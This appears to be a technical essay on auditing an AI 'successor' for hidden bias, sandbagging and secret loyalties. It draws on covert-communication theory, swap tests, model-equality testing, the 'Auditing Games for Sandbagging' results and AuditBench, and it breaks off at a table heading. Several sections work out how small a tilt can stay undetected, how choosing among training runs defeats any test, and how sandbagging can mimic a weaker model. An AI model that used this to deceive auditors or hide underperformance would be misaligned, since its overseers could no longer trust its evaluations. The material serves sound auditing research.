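The figures here illustrate the bound and do not come from a published study. Suppose B runs 10,000 tests and A's engineers are willing to let B have an advantage of 0.1. The engineers can then set ε to 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. A will win about 5,010 of the test cases instead of 5,000, while chance typically moves that count by 50. If the successor then decides a billion balanced disputes, it will move a million of them from B to A.

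Suppose B audits all billion decisions. To keep ε√n at 0.1, the engineers have to reduce ε to about 0.0000032, and A gains only about 3,200 disputes. An honest successor's coin tosses would typically move the total by about 16,000 either way by chance, so A's gain would be only about a fifth of that.

| Rulings B examines | Largest ε for an advantage of 0.1 | Extra wins for A in a billion decisions |
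|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000032 | 3,200 |

A's gain is proportional to the number of decisions and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so B needs 100 times as many tests to cut the gain to a tenth.

To gain the full million disputes, A also needs B to stop counting after the initial tests. A tilt of 0.001 becomes clear after about 2.7 million balanced rulings. At a billion rulings a year, the successor would make that many in a day, and A would have gained about 2,700 disputes. Continuing to count helps B only if B can identify the balanced disputes and can still replace the successor.

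The engineers also have to choose the size of the tilt before they know how many tests B will run. If they plan for 10,000 and B runs four million, A will win 4,000 more than half of them, while chance typically accounts for a difference of only 1,000. B could then tell a tilted successor from an honest one, with an error rate of about 2% in either case. So B has good reason to keep the number of tests secret.

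### The square-root law

Communication engineers call this trade-off the square-root law. In their standard setting, Alice wants to send Bob a radio message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie only has to decide whether he is receiving plain noise or noise with something added; he doesn't need to read the message.

Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can reliably send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping Willie's two error probabilities as close as she likes to those of random guessing. If the message grows faster than √n, then for large n either Willie almost certainly detects it or Bob can't decode it reliably. Transmitting for 100 times as long therefore lets Alice send only about ten times as much, and the number of bits per use falls towards zero as n grows.

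The proof follows the same steps as the one for tilted rulings. If the noise has power σ² and Alice adds a random signal of power P, each use of the channel gives Willie about P²/(4σ⁴) nats. Pinsker's inequality limits his advantage over n uses to

(P/2σ²)√(n/2).

With 10,000 uses and an allowed advantage of 0.1, Alice's signal can have about 0.28% of the noise's power. Over n uses, her power per use has to shrink as 1/√n, so her total power grows only as √n. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in their overview, *Hiding Information in Noise*, that the total power of the noise also varies by an amount proportional to √n. Willie can detect a signal much stronger than this variation with a simple power meter if he knows how strong the noise should be.

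For the successor, the coin tosses in balanced cases are the noise and the tilt is the signal. A has an easier task than Alice in one respect, because it doesn't have to decode anything. It benefits from the extra wins even if it never learns which they were. Alice and Bob generally have to share a secret codebook in advance so that Bob can recognise a message that looks like noise to Willie.

Under the square-root law of steganography, a sender who lacks a complete statistical model of the files used to hide messages, such as images, can safely change about √n of a file's n symbols. This is enough to hide on the order of √n log n bits. The extra factor of log n arises because the recipient gets the file without noise. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods, with payloads and images of various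 sizes. The results closely matched the law.

*Fundamental Limits of Communication With Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2016) proves the law for channels with a limited set of symbols, which are closer to a successor's yes-or-no rulings. The result holds only if the sender can't imitate silence by mixing other symbols. A sender that can do this may be able to transmit at a constant rate without detection, as *Optimal Throughput for Covert Communication Over a Classical-Quantum Channel* (Wang, 2016) shows for a related class of channels.

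This condition explains why the law applies to every tilt but not to every secret message. An even mixture of rulings for A and B looks exactly like a fair coin, so with a secret tie-breaking function like the one described earlier, a key holder could read one bit from every balanced ruling. But an even mixture gives A only half the wins, and to get more A has to change the proportions, which B can measure by counting the rulings.

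Wang adds that where the square-root law applies, the sender can use a code only once, because Willie would eventually discover repeated transmissions. A's budget does not renew either. Suppose the tilt is 0.001 and B runs 10,000 fresh tests every year. The limit on B's advantage is 0.1 after one year, but it reaches 1 after 100 years and no longer protects A.

### When the observer doesn't know the noise

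The law applies when Willie knows the statistics of the noise. If the noise power fluctuates unpredictably, Alice may be able to send a number of bits proportional to n. According to Bash and colleagues, she can do this even when the noise power stays within fixed limits, because Willie has no constant baseline. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect when an accomplice transmits interference at a randomly varying strength.

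A could gain far more if B knows the honest rate only approximately. Suppose B knows only that honest successors rule for A in between 49% and 51% of a certain type of case. If the true figure is 50%, A can add a tilt of 0.01 and stay within the range however many cases B counts. Over a billion decisions, A would gain ten million, compared with 3,200 when B knows the honest rate exactly and audits everything. Balanced cases avoid this problem because the honest rate is ½ by definition. In other cases, the range depends on how much honest models vary.

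By contrast, Willie's uncertainty about when Alice transmits helps her only a little. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result for a sender who secretly picks one of T time slots, each n channel uses long. The message length can then grow as √(n log T), up to a maximum proportional to n. With 1,000 slots, ignoring constants, Alice could send about 2.6 times as much as in a slot Willie knew about. A successor that tilted one secretly chosen batch of rulings out of 1,000 would gain a similar factor.

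If Willie's channel has no noise, Alice can't hide anything. The shape of the noise matters too. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the square-root limit to many kinds of noise, but shows that hidden communication is impossible when the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range. A signal would sometimes push the reading outside that range, which noise alone could never do. One-sided disputes give B a similar way to detect bias if an honest successor never gets them wrong.

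### Subtracting what the tester can predict

Ahmadi and colleagues consider a Willie who has all the additional information he could physically obtain. He knows the timing, the protocol and the properties of the channel, and can estimate any public broadcast that masks Alice's signal. He subtracts this estimate from what he receives and looks for Alice's signal in the remainder.

The remainder has variance σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e², where σ_W² comes from Willie's receiver and σ_e² from errors in his estimate. If σ_B² is the noise at Bob's receiver and δ the permitted relative entropy in nats, the most Alice can send is about

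(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) √(δn) bits.

Better information for Willie lowers σ_e², so Alice can hide less. In one numerical example, σ_W² and σ_e² are both 2, and Alice can send twice as much as she could if Willie's estimate were perfect. But even a perfect estimate leaves the receiver noise, so the total she can send still grows with √n. The result assumes the remaining noise follows a bell curve whose variance Willie knows, so it doesn't cover lasting uncertainty about that variance.

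B can do something similar when the successor divides land instead of naming a winner. Suppose A's share varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.3, mostly because the merits differ. With 10,000 tests and an allowed advantage of 0.1, A can hide an average gain of about 0.0006 per case. If B can predict the effect of the merits well enough to reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 0.1, A can hide only 0.0002. To achieve this without the predictions, B would need nine times as many tests. (These figures assume bell-curve variation and an honest average that B knows.)

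### Exchanging the names

B can also control for the merits without predicting them. In a swap test, B submits a dispute, exchanges the names of A and B throughout the file, and submits it again. If the successor decides on the merits, the stronger position wins both times, so A wins one version and B wins the other.

An outcome is asymmetric when the same party wins both versions. These outcomes can happen by chance in close cases, but they should favour A and B equally often. B therefore counts the pairs that each party wins twice and compares the totals.

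The test needs no reference model, because B only has to know that exchanging the names should exchange the parties' chances, not how an honest successor would decide the dispute. Some of an honest successor's faults also cancel out. For example, a successor that favours whichever party the file names first will rule for A in one version and for B in the other, which adds to neither total.

Pairing also reduces the noise. Suppose B has 10,000 disputes, of which one in ten is a near tie. An honest successor would decide the near ties by coin toss and the rest on the merits. The altered successor raises A's chance of winning a near tie from 0.5 to 0.55. A then wins both versions of about 302 of the 1,000 near ties, and B wins both versions of about 202. With an honest successor, each total would average 250, and the two would typically differ by about 22. A difference of 100 is therefore strong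 evidence of a tilt.

If B instead submitted 20,000 different disputes once each, the tilt would again give A 100 extra wins. But A's total would typically vary by about 71, because the merits would favour A in some disputes and B in others. B would need 200,000 rulings to match the strength of evidence the swap test gives with 20,000. B would also have to assume that A's cases were no stronger than B's on average.

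In exactly balanced cases the merits add no noise, so swapping names doesn't by itself reduce the number of rulings B needs. B needs far fewer if it runs the successor on its own computers and uses the same random numbers for both versions of a case. An honest successor that ignored names would then rule for a different party in each version. With a tilt of ε, the same party would win both versions in a fraction 2ε of pairs. For ε = 0.001, B would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such pair in 1,500, whereas it would need 2.7 million cases if it only counted rulings.

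Language models are unlikely to meet this standard exactly, because they calculate their probabilities from the whole file, including the names. Even an honest successor might produce a few asymmetric outcomes, and B would then have to compare the two totals again. B could also replace the names with neutral labels before the successor sees the file. That would block a tilt that depends only on the names, but other details might still identify A.

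A bank could also use this test on the loan model that Anwar and colleagues trained to favour Welsh applicants, by submitting the same application under both nationalities and comparing the decisions.

### Where the swap test misleads

A swap test can miss a bias that works through something other than the name. Suppose A is upstream of B in every real water dispute, and the successor favours the upstream party in 55% of near ties. When B swaps the names, B is upstream in the file, and the successor favours B by the same amount. The two totals are about equal, even though the real A benefits in every water dispute. To find this bias, B would have to swap the parties' positions on the river while leaving their names and everything else unchanged. It would then have to decide whether being upstream is a legitimate reason to win.

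The test can also raise a false alarm when the parties differ in relevant ways. Suppose B has broken two earlier water agreements and A has broken none. The successor might know this from its training data even if the case file doesn't mention it, and could then have a fair reason to trust A's promises more in both versions. B would see an asymmetry caused by its own record rather than by a hidden goal. If the file does mention the broken agreements, the swapped version would falsely list them under A, and the successor may recognise the file as a test.

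The bound ε√n also applies only to independent decisions, but ten rewordings of one dispute may all produce the same ruling. In the worst case, B learns no more from 10,000 tests made from 1,000 disputes than from one test per dispute. A could then hide a tilt of about 0.0032 instead of 0.001.

### When a tiny tilt matters

A tilt of 0.001 can gain A a large amount if the successor decides enough disputes. Over a billion disputes worth $100 each, A gains $100 million. But this only raises A's share of everything in dispute from 50% to 50.1%, and B might reasonably accept that risk if the alternative were no shared successor. The tilt would also barely change A's chance of winning any single dispute, including one over the river basin.

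Small gains matter more when they compound. Suppose the parties start with equal resources, and each ruling multiplies the ratio of the winner's resources to the loser's by 1.001. After 10,000 rulings, a tilt of 0.001 gives A about 20 more wins than B and a lead in resources of only 2%. Chance alone would typically leave one party about 10% ahead. After a million rulings, the tilt gives A 2,000 more wins than B and 7.4 times B's resources. Chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 2.7.

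B may then be too slow to catch the tilt by counting rulings as they happen. By the time B has seen 2.7 million rulings and can identify the tilt with 5% error rates, A will typically have more than 200 times B's resources. If B runs a million tests beforehand, the engineers have to reduce the tilt to 0.0001 to keep B's advantage at 0.1. That tilt would give A only about 1.7 times B's resources after 2.7 million rulings, less than the difference chance would typically produce.

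A small tilt can also decide a close vote. Suppose a million undecided citizens each ask the successor which side to support, and follow its advice. An honest successor recommends each side with probability ½, so each has an even chance of a majority. With a tilt of 0.001, A's side can expect 501,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 500, so it wins about 98% of the time.

This works only if the vote is very close. If B's side would otherwise expect 505,000 votes, the tilt reduces that to 504,000, and B's side still wins. But in an evenly divided vote, 10,000 tests give B little protection. To limit A's chance of a majority to about 58% while allowing the engineers the same 0.1 risk, B would need a million tests, as many as there are voters.

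## Slight underperformance and the missing standard of comparison

B can detect a tilt in balanced cases because it knows that an honest successor would rule for A in half of them. B has no such figure for much of the successor's other work. Suppose the successor also checks the water levels that A reports for its reservoirs. B tests it on 10,000 reports that B has falsified, and the successor catches 7,800. B doesn't know whether an honest successor would have caught 7,800 or 8,000. If it would have caught 8,000, this successor is letting some of A's false reports through.

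B may know the honest score exactly, roughly or not at all, depending on its reference. The table lists the possible references from strongest to weakest.

| Reference | What B can find with it | What limits B |
|---|---|---|
| The honest model itself | Any difference that an efficient test can pick up | The number of queries |
| A written specification | Breaches of the rules and rates it sets | Whatever it leaves open |
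| Correct answers | Mistakes | Honest models make mistakes too |
| Other models trained the same way | A score outside the honest range | Variation between training runs |
| Nothing | Behaviour that no honest model would show | Most hidden goals don't cause any |

A and B can supply some of the missing standards by agreeing on them before training starts. If they agree that the successor may postpone at most 10% of hearings, B can count the postponements and object to a rate of 12%, whatever the cause. The swap test also relies on a specification. But A and B can't sensibly specify how many false reports the successor should catch, because nobody knows before training how capable it will be.

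### Comparing a model with an honest copy

Companies that sell access to language models can replace a model with a cheaper one without telling their customers, who see only the replies. If the original model's weights are public, though, anyone can run it and compare its replies with the company's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the original model, then counts the positions at which pairs of replies differ. If replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source, the service is probably not running the original. With 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt from each source, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a model that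 used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed.

A tester with an honest copy of the model doesn't have to guess what a change affects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and still detected the change more than half the time when they tested it on continuing Wikipedia passages. Comparing accuracy alone can miss large differences. In one of their comparisons, two versions of a Llama model were about equally bad at programming problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

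Later tests need far fewer queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which the model's two most probable first words are tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. With five such prompts and three one-word replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 over many kinds of change, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The test by Gao and colleagues reached only 0.61 at the same cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also detects a single step of fine-tuning from one-word replies, but it needs services that reveal their models' word probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace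 did so.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a replacement the provider had announced. They compared each service with itself at an earlier date. If A's engineers had tilted the successor before B's first query, the method would detect no change.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check resellers by asking models to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have marked preferences in such choices, and these preferences vary by model. The tester asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 stored answers from the official service. For the four models on which Miao and colleagues examined costs, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

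The four models were an easy case, because the alternative was always a completely different model. A reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Harmless changes of settings can also cause a failure, so a failure shows that something differs but not what. A pass proves even less, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. For this reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as a certificate.

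B could use these methods after accepting a successor to check that A hasn't replaced it, but not to decide whether to accept it. To decide that, B would need to compare it with the successor that A's engineers would have produced had they been honest, and nobody has trained that model.

### How much honest models differ

The closest substitute is a group of models trained in the same way without A's interference. These models differ because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in a random order. Suppose honest successors postpone 10% of hearings on average, but the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ = 2 percentage points. If A's successor postpones 12%, B can't tell whether the extra delay comes from a hidden goal or from normal variation between training runs.

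To see how much B can learn in the best case, assume that the honest rates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the hidden goal moves the whole curve up by ε. Assume also that B knows all three numbers and has watched so many hearings that it knows the delivered successor's rate exactly. The two curves cross at μ + ε/2. Above that point an altered successor is the more likely explanation, so B's best test is to output "altered" whenever the rate is higher. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, an altered successor exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(ε/2σ) and an honest one with probability 1 − Φ(ε/2σ). Therefore

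advantage = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 ≈ 0.4ε/σ

when ε is small compared with σ. (The 0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π).)

A goal that adds 0.2 points, a tenth of σ, gives B an advantage of 4%. One that adds 2 points gives 38%. The goal would have to add about 6.6 points for B to reach 5% error rates.

The number of queries doesn't appear in the formula. B can measure a rate near 10% to within about 0.3 percentage points from 10,000 hearings, and to within 0.03 from a million. But B has only one successor, and it can't learn from more hearings what other training runs would have produced.

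The same fact limits the harm, because B accepted when it agreed to the training procedure that chance might move the postponement rate by 2 points in either direction. A goal that adds 0.2 points leaves B only slightly worse off than what it had already accepted.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured σ directly. They trained ten language models, each with seven billion parameters, that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of scores between runs was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions about how everyday scenes continue. It was 0.80 on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,165 science questions, and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100 questions about causes and effects. If the average score of honest models is known, the formula above implies that a hidden loss of 2 points would almost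 certainly show on HellaSwag. The advantage would be 0.79 on ARC-Challenge and 0.36 on COPA.

Some of this variation comes from the test being short, since one model may happen to know a few answers that another gets wrong. A longer test would reduce this chance variation, but not the variation from real differences in ability. Madaan and colleagues also found that results were less noisy when they recorded the probability a model gave to an answer instead of marking it right or wrong.

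Variation can be much larger after fine-tuning on a small dataset. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error from the choice of questions, which was about 3.4 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions. The seed used when generating answers also adds variation, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from it on small mathematics tests. B can average out the noise from generating answers by asking the same model again, but averaging over training runs requires more training.

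Repeated training runs are expensive. The model collection *Pythia* (2023) contains one run of each model, because 25 runs of each would have cost about $10 million. If B can afford only one honest run for comparison and knows nothing else about μ, that run is as variable as the successor, and the 0.4 in the formula falls to 0.28.

### Training twice and keeping the better result

A's engineers can exploit this variation without planting anything or tampering with the random numbers. They train two successors honestly, measure both on a score that A cares about, deliver the one that favours A more, and delete the other.

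No test can detect this with an advantage above 25%. To see why, rank each successor by the fraction u of honest training runs that score lower. For one honest run, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The better of two runs is below a given u only if both are, which has probability u². B's best test is to output "altered" when the successor is in the upper half. An honest successor is there half the time and the better of two is there three quarters of the time, so the advantage is

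3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

This assumes that the two runs are independent. It covers every test, even one with full access to the weights and unlimited time, because once the score is fixed, the selected successor is a random draw from the honest ones with that score. It contains no planted mechanism for a test to find. B might do worse than 25%, for instance because it doesn't know which score A used.

If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the better of two runs gains A about 0.56σ on average, or 1.1 points in the postponed hearings example. Keeping the best of ten gains 1.54σ but raises the largest possible advantage to about 70%.

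Neither limit amounts to cryptographic undetectability, because an advantage of 4% or 25% is not negligible and A has no key to lengthen to make it smaller. A is protected because B sees only one model. If A delivered many successors from separate training runs, such as one for each river, B could compare their scores with the honest average. If B knew the score and its honest median, B would need about 40 successors to detect, with 5% error rates, that A keeps the better of two runs. B would need about 1,100 to detect a goal that adds a tenth of σ.

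B can also prevent the problem if both parties contribute to the random seed and B can inspect the data and repeat the training exactly. A can then no longer choose between runs, and B obtains the honest model as a reference. For a large successor, this means paying for the training twice.

### Why a score shows only a minimum of ability

Correct answers give B only a lower limit on what the successor can do, although they might seem to make honest models unnecessary for comparison. In the reservoir test, B knows which reports are false, so it can measure exactly how many the successor catches. A model that catches 78% of false reports without guessing can catch at least 78%, and may be able to catch more.

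Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. Researchers worry about it mainly in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. B worries about the opposite, that the successor will be a little less able whenever good work would hurt A.

With a reference, B can detect a small loss in accuracy. To distinguish 80% accuracy from 78% with 5% error rates, B needs to ask each model about 9,000 questions, or ask just one model about 4,500 if it already knows that the honest level is 80%. If B gives both models the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, about 2,700 questions are enough.

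Without a reference, B cannot detect slight underperformance, however many questions it asks. After ten million reports, B would know that the successor catches 78% but not whether an honest one would catch 80%. If the successor makes the same mistakes as an honest but slightly weaker model, any black-box test that accepts the weaker model will also accept the successor. This protection doesn't depend on a key or a hard mathematical problem, and a single honest successor of known ability would end it. A cryptographically undetectable change, by contrast, stays hidden even from a tester who has the honest model for comparison.

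On multiple-choice tests, B can compare a model's score with chance. A model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right. On 1,000 questions, guessing would produce a score of 20% or less in fewer than one test in 5,000, so a model with that score very probably knows many of the answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychologists, who use it to identify patients exaggerating a memory problem. In its experiments, however, small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one Llama model chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. B could look for such patterns, but the paper concedes that a more capable model could imitate both the accuracy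 and the answer positions of an honest one. Comparison with chance also cannot reveal a drop from 80% to 78%, because both scores are far above 25%.

### The auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can detect sandbagging that someone has tried to hide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, collaborated on the work with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic.

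A red team prepared five language models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging: they scored at least ten percentage points lower on one or more tests unless the input contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models could score higher. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not sandbagging, although some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and to state its confidence in each verdict.

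The blue team had only a weak reference, a small Llama model that it knew to be honest. The rules barred the team from working out which public models the five came from, because it could then have compared the five models' scores with the originals' scores.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. The table shows how confident the team was after each phase that each model was sandbagging.

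| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's verdict counted as correct if its confidence in sandbagging was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. By this standard, the team was right about one of the five models after the first phase and two after the second. In the first phase it even named Cedar as the only model to deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team overstated its confidence, but its ranking of the models was also poor.

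The missing reference explains much of this. Cedar's mistakes closely resembled those of a weaker model, so its transcripts looked innocent. Yew's parameter count, by contrast, suggested a larger model than it was, so its honest scores would have looked low for that size. The probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

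The game may have been harder than an ordinary audit, because the red team designed its models to defeat these particular methods. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, transcripts and prompting mostly worked, although the blue team missed one of two sandbagging models. There were ten models and one blue team in all, so Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general detection rate. But the hidden losses were at least ten points, which made the game easier than B's task in that respect. Measuring a two-point loss would take about 25 times as many questions as measuring a ten-point loss, even with a good reference.

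### Recovering withheld ability

Training did succeed at a different task. When Taylor and colleagues trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration from the affected test, both recovered their full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak was sandbagging, but later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have caught Oak.

This training worked better for restoring ability than for identifying sandbagging, because some of the honest models improved as well. If B trained a copy of the successor on a few correctly labelled reservoir reports and the share it caught rose from 78% to 80%, the successor might have been holding back or might have learned something new. B may not need to know which, because it could use the retrained successor in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers as a precaution.

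Earlier experiments had given similar results. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a restricted domain. In the auditing games, however, demonstrations from tests on which a model was not sandbagging didn't help. B should therefore expect to need correct demonstrations of the task it is worried about. If B has none but can judge the quality of an answer, reinforcement learning often works too, though somewhat less reliably.

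All these models held back because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags to pursue a goal of its own might be harder to restore.

Another method needs no demonstrations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) adds small random numbers to a model's weights. This normally damages a model, so its score should fall. If the score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted whatever was holding the model back. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, adding noise once improved a model told to underperform by more than it ever improved the same model without that instruction. B would compare the successor with a damaged copy of itself, so this is one of the few tests that need almost no outside reference. B would still have to know how much honest models sometimes improve by luck, and an improvement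 of one or two points could easily be luck. After the auditing games, Taylor and colleagues tried a related technique that adds noise to a model's internal activity. They found it promising but had no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

More recent work looks inside the model for the mechanism that suppresses its ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes interventions that restore the ability directly. These require access to the weights, which the paper notes is already enough to recover the ability by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes vary in quality from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they were not trained on.

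### A month of degraded answers

Small losses in quality can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them and the correct version is available for comparison. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. By then, about 30% of the people using its coding tool, Claude Code, had sent at least one message that was misrouted.

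Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem. Anthropic blames this partly on relying too much on noisy evaluations, and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Two more faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, added to the confusion by causing different symptoms on different platforms.

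A rough calculation shows how hard the first fault was to see in an average. Suppose, for illustration, that correctly routed requests succeeded 80% of the time and misrouted ones 50%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success falls by 0.24 points. To detect that drop with 5% error rates, engineers would need about 600,000 test requests through the faulty system and as many through a correct one. With 16% misrouted, about 1,600 through each would be enough. If they had known to compare the two kinds of server directly, they would have needed about 50 requests to each.

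## Looking for a goal nobody has named: the cost of the search and the results of audits

Like Anthropic's engineers, who didn't know which servers to compare, B may not know where to look. The sampling test needs a score, but B can't tell from the proof which one to use. The successor might favour A, a company that A owns, or whichever party wants to build more data centres. B has to think of these possibilities and compute a score for each, which takes more work than collecting the rulings.

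### Checking a million suspicions at once

Suppose B lists m candidate scores and knows the honest average of each. It samples k cases, computes every score on every case, and raises an alarm if any average is more than ε/2 from its honest value. By Hoeffding's inequality, chance moves a particular average that far, in either direction, with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The probability that this happens to at least one of the m averages is at most m times as large. To keep it below a permitted error δ, B needs

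k = 2 ln(2m/δ)/ε²

cases. The table assumes ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Candidate scores (m) | Cases needed (k) | Score calculations (m × k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| 1,000 | 212,000 | 212 million |
| 1 million | 350,000 | 350 billion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1.5 million | 2 × 10³⁶ |

Testing a million candidates takes less than five times as many cases as testing one, because each doubling of the list adds only about 14,000 cases. The number of calculations grows much faster, because B must calculate every candidate score on every case. If each calculation takes a microsecond, B can check a million scores in about four days. If each requires a language model to read the ruling, at a hundredth of a cent per reading, the same check costs $35 million.

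The last row is roughly the number of 100-bit programs. B could collect enough rulings to check them all, but no computer could finish the calculations.

The formula also keeps B from mistaking coincidences for hidden goals. If B allowed each of the million scores a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest successor would set off about 50,000 alarms. B runs the same risk if it reads the rulings first and then invents a suspicion to fit them. Among 10,000 disputes, A will probably have done unusually well in some kind of case, such as disputes about wells filed on a Tuesday. B can add that pattern to its list but has to test it on fresh cases.

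This assumes that B can compute every score on the same cases. That works for questions such as whether A won or how long the hearing took. But if one candidate concerns dam safety and another fishing quotas, B may need separate test cases for each. At 350,000 cases per candidate, a million candidates would take 350 billion rulings.

B will miss a goal that changes none of the listed scores, however many cases it samples. If every score on the list concerns who wins, a successor that rules evenly but always hears A's urgent cases first will pass.

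### Listing who might benefit

A secret loyalty has to serve somebody, and only so many actors could plausibly plant one in an advanced model: governments, large companies, AI developers, powerful individuals and perhaps terrorist groups. That list is long but finite, and may be shorter than it looks. A tester can start with the most likely candidates, for example by investigating whether a model favours its own developer. There is no comparable way to investigate whether a model has any password at all, because a password can be any string and nobody can list the possibilities.

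Checking each name takes much more work than trying a password, though, which takes one query. To check for loyalty to a government, an auditor needs many different situations in which that government has something to gain, and some way to tell favouritism from noise. If a password activates the loyalty, knowing the beneficiary doesn't reveal the password.

The list of possible beneficiaries also has to include obscure ones. Language models contain a lot of information about little-known organisations, so an attacker may not have to teach a model who a minor beneficiary is or what it wants. It is less clear how much training would make the model reliably pursue those interests.

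A is already B's prime suspect, but the search is difficult because A could benefit in many ways and under many conditions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) consider testing every combination of beneficiary and activating condition, and conclude that this would take too much computation even for a moderately broad set of hypotheses. With 200 beneficiaries, 1,000 conditions and 20 audits for each combination, testing them all would take four million audits. The logarithm in the formula doesn't reduce this number, because each combination needs its own conversations. They suggest starting with the most threatening candidates and using similarities between conditions to rule some out.

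Looking for a loyalty that affects everyday answers takes less work, because a tester can score one large sample of those answers for favouritism towards every organisation that appears in it often enough.

### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers have tested auditors by planting a goal in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the hidden goal. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about its goal never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, could recover the goal.

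Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for looking inside it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent found the goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

The main AuditBench collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training on either sample conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. A run succeeded if any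 of the ten guesses was right, and each tool was tested in 16 runs on every model.

| Tool given to the agent | Access | Successful runs |
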